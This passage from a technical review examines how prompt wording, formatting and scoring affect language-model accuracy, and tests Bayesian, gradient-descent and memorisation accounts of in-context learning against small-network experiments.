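Under the conditioning account, rewording a prompt should change the answer only if the new wording matches a different kind of text and that kind of text gives a different answer. For example, medical references and forums may disagree about ibuprofen, but they are unlikely to disagree about the capital of France.

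Familiar wording should also work better, because training does little to correct predictions after rare openings. This prediction doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and it can conflict with the first one. A rare prompt is sometimes the best evidence, as ten heads in a row were for the 70% coin. Finally, if a prompt leaves the model uncertain, answers that are common in text overall should have an advantage over rare ones.

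With enough imagination, one can use the conditioning account to explain almost any effect of wording. The account is more useful if it can predict which of two prompts will work better before anyone tries them.

### Familiar prompts

Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity, which *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines as the exponential of the average log loss per token. If a model gives every token of a prompt a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

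Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts with lower perplexity would work better. For each task, they wrote 4 to 13 prompts by hand, then expanded the set to between 94 and 178 by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and translating them into other languages and back. They tested the prompts, without examples, on OPT and Bloom models with up to 176 billion parameters. When sorting news articles by topic, the largest OPT model scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

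The prediction held best on this task, where the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. For translating single words into nine languages, the correlation between perplexity and the log probability of the right translation was between −0.44 and −0.48. However, the same model's accuracy had a significant negative correlation with perplexity on only four of seven classification tasks. On film reviews, the correct label was more probable after less familiar prompts.

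Part of the effect on translation came from quotation marks. Prompts that put the word to be translated in quotation marks had lower perplexity and did better. Among these prompts, the correlation between perplexity and performance was weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38. The conditioning account could have predicted the benefit from the quotation marks alone, since writers tend to use them when they discuss a word as a word, as in a language lesson.

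Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. On average, the largest OPT model and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten most familiar prompts on a task but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. Chance alone would give less than one. The three most familiar prompts also beat the handwritten ones by an average of only 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, and they did 12.5 points worse on the news topics with Bloom.

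### Answers that compete with their synonyms

The wording of the answer also matters. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice, but a language model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability given to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

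When asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the correct option is written as "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability. The conditioning account predicts the direction of this error, because a model that predicts text should assign higher probability to common expressions than to rare ones.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose that "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.2% after the question and 0.001% after the neutral phrase, while "puddle" has 1% and 0.1%. The question has made the bath 200 times as likely and the puddle only ten times, so the bath wins. In Bayesian terms, the correction removes the prior of the answer:

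P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

Correcting for each answer's prior probability raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage. Perhaps the prior is useful on HellaSwag because a natural continuation should be probable text.

Competition between synonyms can't explain every wrong answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change the model's choice if all strings outside the options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two have 60% and 25%, and other strings share 10%, the top option would still win if all of that 10% were added to the second. A method from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge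 or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase. This raised the scores of right and wrong options by similar amounts, which suggests that awkward phrasing doesn't generally lower the scores of right answers more than those of wrong ones.

### Common and rare versions of one task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that because language models are trained to predict the next word, they should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. It also predicts that they should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has only one correct answer.

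One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. A shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it, while a shift of 2 is no harder but much rarer. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
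| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Write a sentence in Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | Use the ending "-uv" instead | 13% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Sorting numbers served as a control because ascending and descending order were about equally common in a large collection of web text, whereas alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%.

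Any learner does better with more practice, so the effect of frequency is not specific to the conditioning account. The second prediction, that accuracy also depends on the prior probability of the output, is more distinctive. A coded message has only one correct decoding, however improbable, but if the model can't reliably decode some letters, the prior can determine which candidate it produces. For instance, GPT-4 decoded the unusual name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, its accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on improbable sequences of words. On the task of reversing a list of words, it fell from 97% to 53%.

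Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding a sentence by shifting each letter 13 places is the same operation as decoding it. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. The two tasks differ in their output, which is English when decoding and gibberish when encoding. This result is some of the best evidence for the conditioning account, which predicted an effect that few people would have expected from the task itself.

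McCoy and colleagues' tests of wording gave mixed results. As predicted, GPT-4 did better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. But it also did much better when the prompt began with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which contains no useful information. The sentence may have helped by suggesting a formal exercise, but that explanation relies on hindsight.

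They also had GPT-4 multiply three-digit numbers written in four ways. It got 46% right with digits, 39% with lower-case words, 35% with words in capitals and 17% with words in aLtErNaTiNg capitals. Only the differences between alternating capitals and the other formats were statistically significant. Alternating capitals are rare, and people mostly use them to mock someone, so we would expect a worse result whether the cause is the model's unfamiliarity with the format or the format being evidence that a correct answer is less likely to follow.

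A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models on the rare versions, nearly matching its own results on the common ones. The gap returned on harder tests. For example, o1 sorted words that all began with "i" more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

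When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens with second letters. Newer models may make too few mistakes on such tasks for accuracy to show any effect of probability, though the length of their reasoning might still show one.

### Colons, spaces and capitals

The effects of punctuation and layout are much harder to predict. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, took 53 tasks and tried ten plausible formats for each, keeping the instruction and examples the same. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and on several tasks it was over 70. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem. These are the effects of single changes, each on a different task:

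| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Remove the space between the colons and the text | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Put "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The conditioning account predicts that format can matter, since different kinds of documents are formatted differently. But it doesn't obviously explain why lower case would help on one task and capitals on another.

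A small shift in probability could explain the size of the first effect, because Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label had the highest probability. If several labels are nearly tied, a format that slightly favours one can change a large share of the answers. In the first task, the model sorted passages into four types of stereotype, so random guessing would have scored 25%. Its score of 4.3% suggests that it gave nearly every passage the same wrong label. The colons may therefore have been only weak evidence for that label, but this doesn't explain why they favoured it.

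A more serious problem is that how well a format worked on one model was only weakly related to how well it worked on another. Between the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, when one was ahead by at least two points in one format, it was behind by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. Meta trained both on the same mix of text, so a given format should have been the same evidence for both.

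The effects of different details did not seem to add together either. Sclar and colleagues changed a prompt's format twice, one detail at a time, and compared accuracy across the three formats. If each detail were a separate piece of evidence with a fixed effect, changes to two different details should move accuracy in the same direction about half the time. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, the same as for three random numbers. This isn't conclusive, because some pairs of changes may have involved the same detail and each accuracy came from only 250 questions, both of which would bring the share closer to a third. But it doesn't support the idea that format works as a collection of independent clues.

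### Instructions that do not describe the task

If a prompt is evidence of the task, a false description of the task should make the model perform worse. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this by having a model decide whether one sentence implied another. Some prompts asked that question, some asked a different one, and some inserted an irrelevant remark, such as advice on boiling bonito flakes.

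They fine-tuned most of their models on the examples, which makes those results less relevant to prompting. GPT-3, however, received 16 examples in the prompt, and it did about equally well with correct, misleading and irrelevant instructions. The conditioning account might predict this, because 16 examples are much stronger evidence than one sentence. But it would then also predict that the examples make up for a missing instruction, and they did not. When the prompt contained only the pairs of sentences and their labels, GPT-3's accuracy was below 50%. Punctuation may be part of the reason, since even the irrelevant remark about bonito flakes was followed by the second sentence in quotation marks and a question mark.

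Without examples, GPT-3 did little better than chance, so the clearest test is T0++, a model tuned on instructions for many other tasks. It scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the correct instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged the grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction. On average, though, it did better with correct instructions than with any other kind.

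In ordinary text, a question about grammar leads to an answer about grammar, so the account makes the wrong prediction here if we apply it to web text. The account could still hold if T0++ learned during tuning that two sentences and a yes-or-no question usually call for a comparison. That is plausible, but nobody measured how often this was true of the tuning data, so the explanation is after the fact. The result also resembles Gupta and colleagues' finding that base models mostly disregarded a statement of a coin's bias. Instructions may be weaker evidence about both the task and the facts than people assume.

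People might not do much worse with such prompts, since someone who gets two sentences and a strange question might also guess what the examiner wanted. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) notes that Webson and Pavlick's conclusion depends on an assumption about how humans use instructions.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They first scored the answers with conventional methods, which compare the probabilities of the listed options or search the output for an answer in a fixed format. Then they had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

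On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where conventional scoring already recognised equivalent formulas, the two methods gave similar results.

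This casts doubt on the size of the effects that Sclar and colleagues reported, because they mostly ranked options by probability. They also tried checking whether the output began with the expected answer, which produced even larger gaps, but that method is rigid too. The two studies also differ in that Sclar and colleagues gave examples in the prompt and mostly tested older models without instruction tuning.

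Rigid scoring is a bigger problem for benchmarks than for the conditioning account. If a change of format makes a model write "(B)" instead of "B", a rigid scorer may wrongly mark the answer incorrect. But the model's predictions have still changed, and the account predicts the direction of the change because documents usually keep to one style.

Hua and colleagues' data show that wording still affects the content of answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most probable token.

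Average accuracy stayed level because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is another difficulty for the conditioning account, because a template that suggested a more competent writer should have improved answers across the whole test. The changes look more like small disturbances to answers the model was unsure of.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Rewording the questions lowers accuracy more consistently than rewording the instructions around them. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found drops of 6 to 10 points on paraphrased ARC questions for two models with 7 billion parameters. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models and also found lower accuracy, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. Average accuracy was 54% for both the first and the last paraphrase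 of each question, so only the original wording had an advantage. The likely reason is that the original phrasing was familiar, because the training data included some of these questions or very similar texts.

Larger commercial models have the same weakness. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing individual words and adding context lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open models, although padding the prompt did little harm. GPT-5 had high accuracy on the original prompts but the largest drops of any model. It ran with minimal thinking, so we can't tell from this result whether longer reasoning would have helped.

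Instruction tuning trains a model on more phrasings, but not on all of them. According to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), tuned models still do worse on valid instructions whose phrasing was not in their tuning data. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that newer models rely less on carefully chosen examples but can be sensitive to other things, such as the requested output format and the available tools.

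The effects can be large when a task has no single correct answer. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to choose and rank 20 genes from a list of borderline candidates. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning led to almost identical selections from some models and almost completely different ones from others. This happened even when each prompt gave very stable results across repeated runs, so repetition alone would not have exposed the problem.

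*AlienBench* (2026) had models describe a creature from another planet and scored how novel the creature's structure was. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07, and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. Each wording got only ten responses, so some of this variation is probably chance.

The conditioning account might also explain why some rewordings worked better than others. Two of the five used the vocabulary of biology, one asking for an "organism" and the other for a living being that "evolved" on its planet. All four models scored higher with both of these than with the original prompt. The other three, at least two of which asked for a "creature", beat the original in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Perhaps "organism" steers the models toward scientific writing and "creature" toward fantasy fiction, where aliens often resemble familiar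 animals. This explanation comes after the fact too, but it would be easy to test by writing new prompts in both vocabularies and predicting beforehand which would score higher.

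## What happens on tasks and prompts unlike the training data

The proof that pretraining favours the Bayes predictor doesn't show how a model responds to unusual prompts, which include nearly all few-shot prompts, because pretraining does little to correct predictions after rare openings. The model might still predict as the Bayes predictor would, or it might use a different method that happens to give the same predictions on ordinary text.

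The Bayes predictor has its own problems on unfamiliar tasks. If no training task fits the prompt, it converges on the closest one, as the predictor trained on 20% and 70% coins did with a 60% coin. If the prompt is impossible under every training task, the posterior is zero divided by zero, and Bayes' rule gives no prediction. A network that predicts differently from the Bayes predictor may therefore do better. To test this, researchers train small networks on artificial data for which they can calculate the Bayes predictor or a close substitute.

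### Linear functions from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on numbers instead of text. In each sequence, a hidden list of 20 weights, w, turned each input x into an output:

y = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The network received several inputs with their outputs, all from a linear function with 20 weights, and had to predict the output for one more input. Twenty examples are enough to calculate the weights exactly with least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. On new weights, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1.

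Memorization can't explain this. Training used 32 million lists of weights, but even the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new list. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 lists in training, the network did almost as well on new ones, although the best of the 10,000 would have given an error of about 0.5. A Bayes predictor that assigned probability only to those 10,000 lists would have converged on one of them and done far worse than the network.

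However, the network had not learned a fully general method for linear regression. Tripling all the inputs makes no difference to least squares, but it raised the network's error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58. Tripling the weights instead raised the error only to 0.028. So the network could handle new weights, but only with inputs of roughly the size used in training.

### How many tasks it takes

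In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks. They used lists of eight weights, up to 16 examples per sequence, and outputs with random noise of variance σ² = 0.25. They compared each network with two predictors that estimate the weights differently.

The first is the Bayes predictor for the training tasks. It treats the training lists w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and so on as the only possibilities and averages them according to how well they fit the examples:

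ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where πᵢ ∝ exp[ −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² ]

The second is ridge regression, which is the Bayes predictor if the weights can be any numbers and follow a normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X is the table of example inputs, y is the list of their outputs and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose there is a single weight, which was either 0 or 1 in training but whose true value is now 0.7, and every input is 1. Ignoring the noise, each example multiplies the odds of weight 1 over weight 0 by exp[(0.49 − 0.09)/0.5], or about 2.2. After ten examples the odds are about 3,000 to 1, so the first predictor predicts 1. Ridge regression gives 7/10.25, or about 0.68. More examples bring ridge regression closer to 0.7 but leave the first predictor at 1.

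The networks resembled one predictor or the other, depending on the number of training tasks:

| Training tasks | Predictions | Effect of more training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Close to the Bayes predictor for the training tasks, and poor on new tasks | Closer to that Bayes predictor |
| About 64 to 16,000 | Between the two predictors | Closer to that Bayes predictor |
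| More than about 32,000 | Close to ridge regression, and near-optimal on new tasks | Closer to ridge regression |

The last row is surprising because ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks than the first predictor, so more training moved these networks closer to a predictor that is not the best one for their training data. Blurring of the training tasks due to limited precision does not seem to explain this on its own. Raventós and colleagues blurred the tasks in the first predictor by the amount that most improved its results on new tasks, and the network still did better.

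The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. The threshold rose only from about 16,000 to 65,000 tasks as that number went from 8 to 32, so a network can generalise across the space without training on tasks that cover it.

These results help explain why Xie and colleagues' networks, trained on only five concepts, failed on new ones in GINC. They also show how a model might use a prompt to learn a rule that was absent from its training. Whether they refute the conditioning account depends on the prior. The networks in the last row are not Bayesian if the prior contains only the training tasks. But ridge regression also follows Bayes' rule, with a prior that covers the whole population the researchers drew those tasks from.

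### Gradient descent inside the network

A different explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples. The usual candidate is gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks. It improves an estimate of w in small steps, each in proportion to the remaining errors:

w ← w + η Σⱼ (yⱼ − w · xⱼ) xⱼ

where η sets the size of the steps. Suppose there is one weight, the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and η = 0.1. Starting from zero, the estimate goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the correct value of 2.

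A transformer can do this without changing its own weights. After one step from zero, the prediction for a new input x is

η Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ · x)

This is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. An attention layer computes much the same sum, but normally scales the weights to add up to 1. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) constructs a layer without this scaling that performs exactly one step of gradient descent.

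Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a few ordinary transformer layers can also perform a step of gradient descent, and that a wider network can update the ridge regression solution one example at a time. Such proofs don't show that training finds the required weights, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also trained networks on linear regression. The algorithm that the networks' predictions resembled depended on depth and on the noise in the data, and large networks came close to the Bayes predictor.

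*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that none of this applies to real language models. These experiments tested networks on the same kind of sequence they had trained on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA-7B's weight matrices to be zero, but far fewer are even close to zero. Finally, gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMA's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues reordered eight news classification examples.

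The first objection is strong. The second is weaker, because a network could represent the same vectors in rotated coordinates, and the matrices would then have few zeros. The third rules out only algorithms that use all the examples at once, and it counts equally against a Bayes predictor for independent examples. Shen and colleagues' most direct evidence is that fine-tuning LLaMA on a set of examples changed its output probabilities differently from putting the same examples in the prompt. This result leaves open whether the model runs gradient descent on a smaller model encoded in its activations.

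For linear regression, the two explanations are compatible. With a normal prior on the weights, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w · xⱼ)² − ½ ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The posterior is also a normal distribution, so its highest point is its average, which the Bayes predictor uses. Following the gradient uphill leads to the same point, which is the ridge regression solution. Bayes' rule specifies the answer, and gradient descent is one way to calculate it. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) suggest that small networks resemble gradient descent because a few steps of it are the best approximation to Bayes' rule they can manage.

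The explanations make different predictions when there are few training tasks. Plain gradient descent on the examples doesn't use a list of training tasks, so it can't explain why Raventós and colleagues' networks settled on the nearest training task when trained on 64 or fewer.

### Memorising and generalising predictors

Panwar and colleagues also followed networks during training in Raventós and colleagues' set-up. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, a network first became as good on new tasks as on the training tasks, matching ridge regression, the general solution. As training continued, it got worse on new tasks.

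Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They call the Bayes predictor for the training tasks the memorising predictor, M, and the one for the whole population of tasks the generalising predictor, G. M has a lower loss on the training data, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

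prediction = s × M + (1 − s) × G, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

In these formulas, η is not a step size but the logarithm of the odds in favour of M. N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's. C is the penalty for M's extra complexity:

C = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexities K_M and K_G as the compressed size, in bits, of the code and data that each predictor needs. This left only α, β and γ to fit.

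Early in training, N is small, the penalty dominates, and the network behaves like G. As N grows, the advantage in loss eventually outweighs the penalty, and the network shifts to M. The two predictors have equal weight when

N = (C / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More training tasks increase C, because there is more to store, and reduce ΔL, because a large sample of tasks leads to predictions similar to those from the whole population. If α = 0.5, doubling C makes the shift occur four times as late, and halving ΔL as well makes it sixteen times as late. With enough tasks, the shift may not occur within any realistic amount of training, so the network appears to have crossed a threshold and generalised permanently.

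Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. They used the same three fitted numbers for every network and training stage in a given set-up. For linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. As predicted, the time before a network shifted to memorising grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more, which the fitted formula explained by a smaller penalty for complexity.

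They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when networks train on many tasks. In their urn experiments, even these networks moved slowly towards the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues found no such reversal above the threshold in linear regression, even after two million training steps. The formula is consistent with that result if the reversal would have come later, but allowing for such late reversals makes the formula hard to refute with training runs of ordinary length.

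The formula's weight s depends on training but not on the prompt, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would make it depend on both. Examples that fit none of the training tasks are evidence against M, so they should shift the average towards G. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and they acknowledge that they have yet to extend it to new ones.

They say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This answer can be tested, because they measured complexity separately and used it to predict new results. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model, because nobody can write down its two predictors.

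### Mixtures and new families of functions

So far, the new tasks have been the same kind as the training tasks. Panwar and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of function families. The Bayes predictor for a mixture averages the families' predictions, weighting each by its family's posterior probability.

In one mixture, both families consisted of linear functions of ten inputs. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, while the remaining weights were random. The network's error and the weights implied by its predictions almost exactly matched those of the Bayes predictor for any number of examples. Panwar and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need separate steps for identifying the family and solving the task, because the weighted average does both at once.

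The training data also determined which functions the network favoured when a prompt was ambiguous. After training on waves in which all frequencies were equally common, it favoured none. When low frequencies were more common in training, it favoured them until the prompt contained enough examples to identify the right frequencies. This is compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' penalty for complexity, because that penalty applies to the predictor that training produces, not to the functions the predictor favours.

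*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) also found that networks trained on several families of functions could pick out the right family and do almost as well as networks trained on that family alone. But when a network trained on straight lines and cosine waves had to predict the sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable only if one of the two contributed most of the sum. If both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and fitted neither the examples nor any family in the training data.

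The networks also handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on the most extreme ones. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to learn.

Panwar and colleagues, by contrast, found that networks can learn new families. Each function was a weighted sum of ten terms, such as x₁x₂ or x₃², and each family used a different ten of 55 possible terms, which allows about 29 billion families. Networks trained on only a few families did badly on new ones. As the number of training families increased, up to 5,000, networks came to do equally well on new families and training families, although they did worse on the training families than networks trained on fewer.

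The number of combinations in training probably explains the difference. With 5,000 sets, each term appeared in about 900 of them, alongside many different terms. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network trained on two families that never appeared together, so its data contained no examples of a function from one family added to a function from the other. One could test this explanation by training a network on sums of many pairs of families, then testing it on two of those families that had never been paired in training.

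### Recombining familiar operations

Hahn and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* that in-context learning is possible because language constantly combines familiar parts in new ways. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the possible tasks are a fixed collection of unrelated concepts, whereas Hahn and Goyal assume that a grammar generates documents by combining operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating an operation for each item in a list.

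A prompt that lists countries with their capitals could also be read as a random string of names, or as a list that alternates between capitals and largest cities. The shortest description that fits repeats one operation, which is to name the country's capital. The grammar gives a description with D steps a probability of at least e^(−ρD) for some constant ρ, so short descriptions have a higher prior.

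They prove a bound for an ideal predictor of such documents. If one counts its wrong answers after no examples, one example, two examples and so on, the total is at most proportional to

R + D

where D is the length of the task's description, and R is the extra length needed to describe a repeated operation instead of a single one. If R stays small as the list gets longer, the total number of errors is limited, so the error rate falls towards zero. The simplest kind of grammar can't express this sort of repetition at all, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

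The theory explains how a model could do a task that never appeared in its training text. Suppose a grammar contains 32 equally common operations, so that specifying one takes 5 bits. Specifying two in a row takes 10 bits, whether or not that pair ever occurred in training. A Bayes predictor with this grammar as its prior would therefore have an extra loss on the task of at most 10 bits, plus the bits needed to describe how the operations fit together. Hahn and Goyal report that small transformers trained on text from such a grammar combined skills that had never occurred together in training. The networks also did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, which the theory predicts because each step is then a simpler task.

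The result assumes a perfect predictor for the grammar, but a finite collection of documents doesn't determine the grammar. A Bayes predictor whose prior contained only the combinations in those documents would assign zero probability to all others. As in linear regression, a network succeeds on new tasks by behaving as if its prior were broader than its training data.

Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) draw a more critical conclusion from small-scale experiments in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*. Their transformers could combine familiar parts correctly in cases where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. On unfamiliar prompts, the transformers were also less prone than a Bayes predictor to settle on a single source.

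They compare this second behaviour to tempered Bayesian inference, which weakens the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power τ below 1:

P(z | x) ∝ P(x | z)^τ P(z)

Tempering can help when no source is right. Suppose the predictor that considers only 20% and 70% coins is given 12 heads and 8 tails from a 60% coin. The ordinary odds in favour of the 70% coin are about 1,300 to 1, so it predicts heads with a probability of 70%. With τ = 0.2, the odds are 4.2 to 1 and the prediction is 60.4%. But tempering only delays the problem, because with enough flips the tempered odds also become overwhelming.

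Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain such behaviour. This leaves room for Bayesian inference with a prior like Hahn and Goyal's, which gives new combinations some probability, so the posterior is defined. But that prior would have to come partly from the network and how it was trained, whereas the simplest version of the conditioning account assumes that the prior can be derived from the text alone.

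### Following the wrong prior

The Bayes predictor can also be a good guide to how a network fails. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. They specified the prior completely and drew new probabilities for every sequence, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise.

In one source of sequences, each of the 64 tokens stands for a pair of values between 1 and 8, and each value follows its own Markov chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn only 112 probabilities from a sequence, compared with 4,032 for one that treats the tokens as unrelated. When the tokens stood for the same pairs in every sequence, small networks came close to the Bayes predictor.

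Networks needed more layers and training when the assignment of tokens to pairs was hidden and changed with each sequence. In a version with 16 distinct tokens, two-layer networks still had a loss about 0.14 bits per token higher, after 1,024 tokens, than a predictor that knew the probabilities. A Bayes predictor that ignored the pairs did slightly better, with an excess loss of 0.124 bits. Eight-layer networks with more training had an excess loss of 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits of the Bayes predictor that used the pairs.

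Feder and Urbanke then tested networks trained with the fixed assignment on two kinds of sequence that broke its rules. First they shuffled the meanings of the 64 tokens, so that the values no longer followed separate chains. A Bayes predictor with the training prior keeps assuming separate chains and never recovers, however long the sequence is. In one version of the test, its loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309.

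In the second test, the probabilities changed partway through a sequence. Since the Bayes predictor treats the two chains separately, changing both should increase its loss by twice as much as changing one, or 0.345 bits per token at the point measured. The transformer's loss increased by 0.350 bits. It also jumped at the change and then fell at nearly the same rate as the Bayes predictor's.

Two further tests used sequences like those the networks had trained on. When a token appeared for the first time, the networks used what had followed other tokens to predict what would follow it, but only if this was informative in their training sequences. They also gained from copying earlier continuations under the same conditions as the Bayes predictor did. In one case the gain was 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 bits for the Bayes predictor.

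These networks followed the Bayes predictor even where it was badly wrong, so Ujváry and colleagues' finding that transformers commit less firmly to one source is not a general rule. The results fit better with those of Raventós and colleagues. When every sequence has new probabilities, the memorising and generalising predictors are the same, so the network has only one Bayes predictor to approximate. Feder and Urbanke expect networks to stop matching the Bayes predictor when training data are not fresh draws from a stable source, and it is far from clear that web text consists of such draws. Their largest network also had only 26 million parameters.

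If the match extends to language models, a model should keep making the same kind of error on text that breaks the rules of its training data, however long the prompt is. It should also adapt slowly when the rules change partway through. But when Gupta and colleagues tested language models on coin flips, the models adapted faster than a predictor that assumes a fixed coin would, perhaps because subjects and speakers often change in the middle of a document.

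## What the inferred task looks like inside the network

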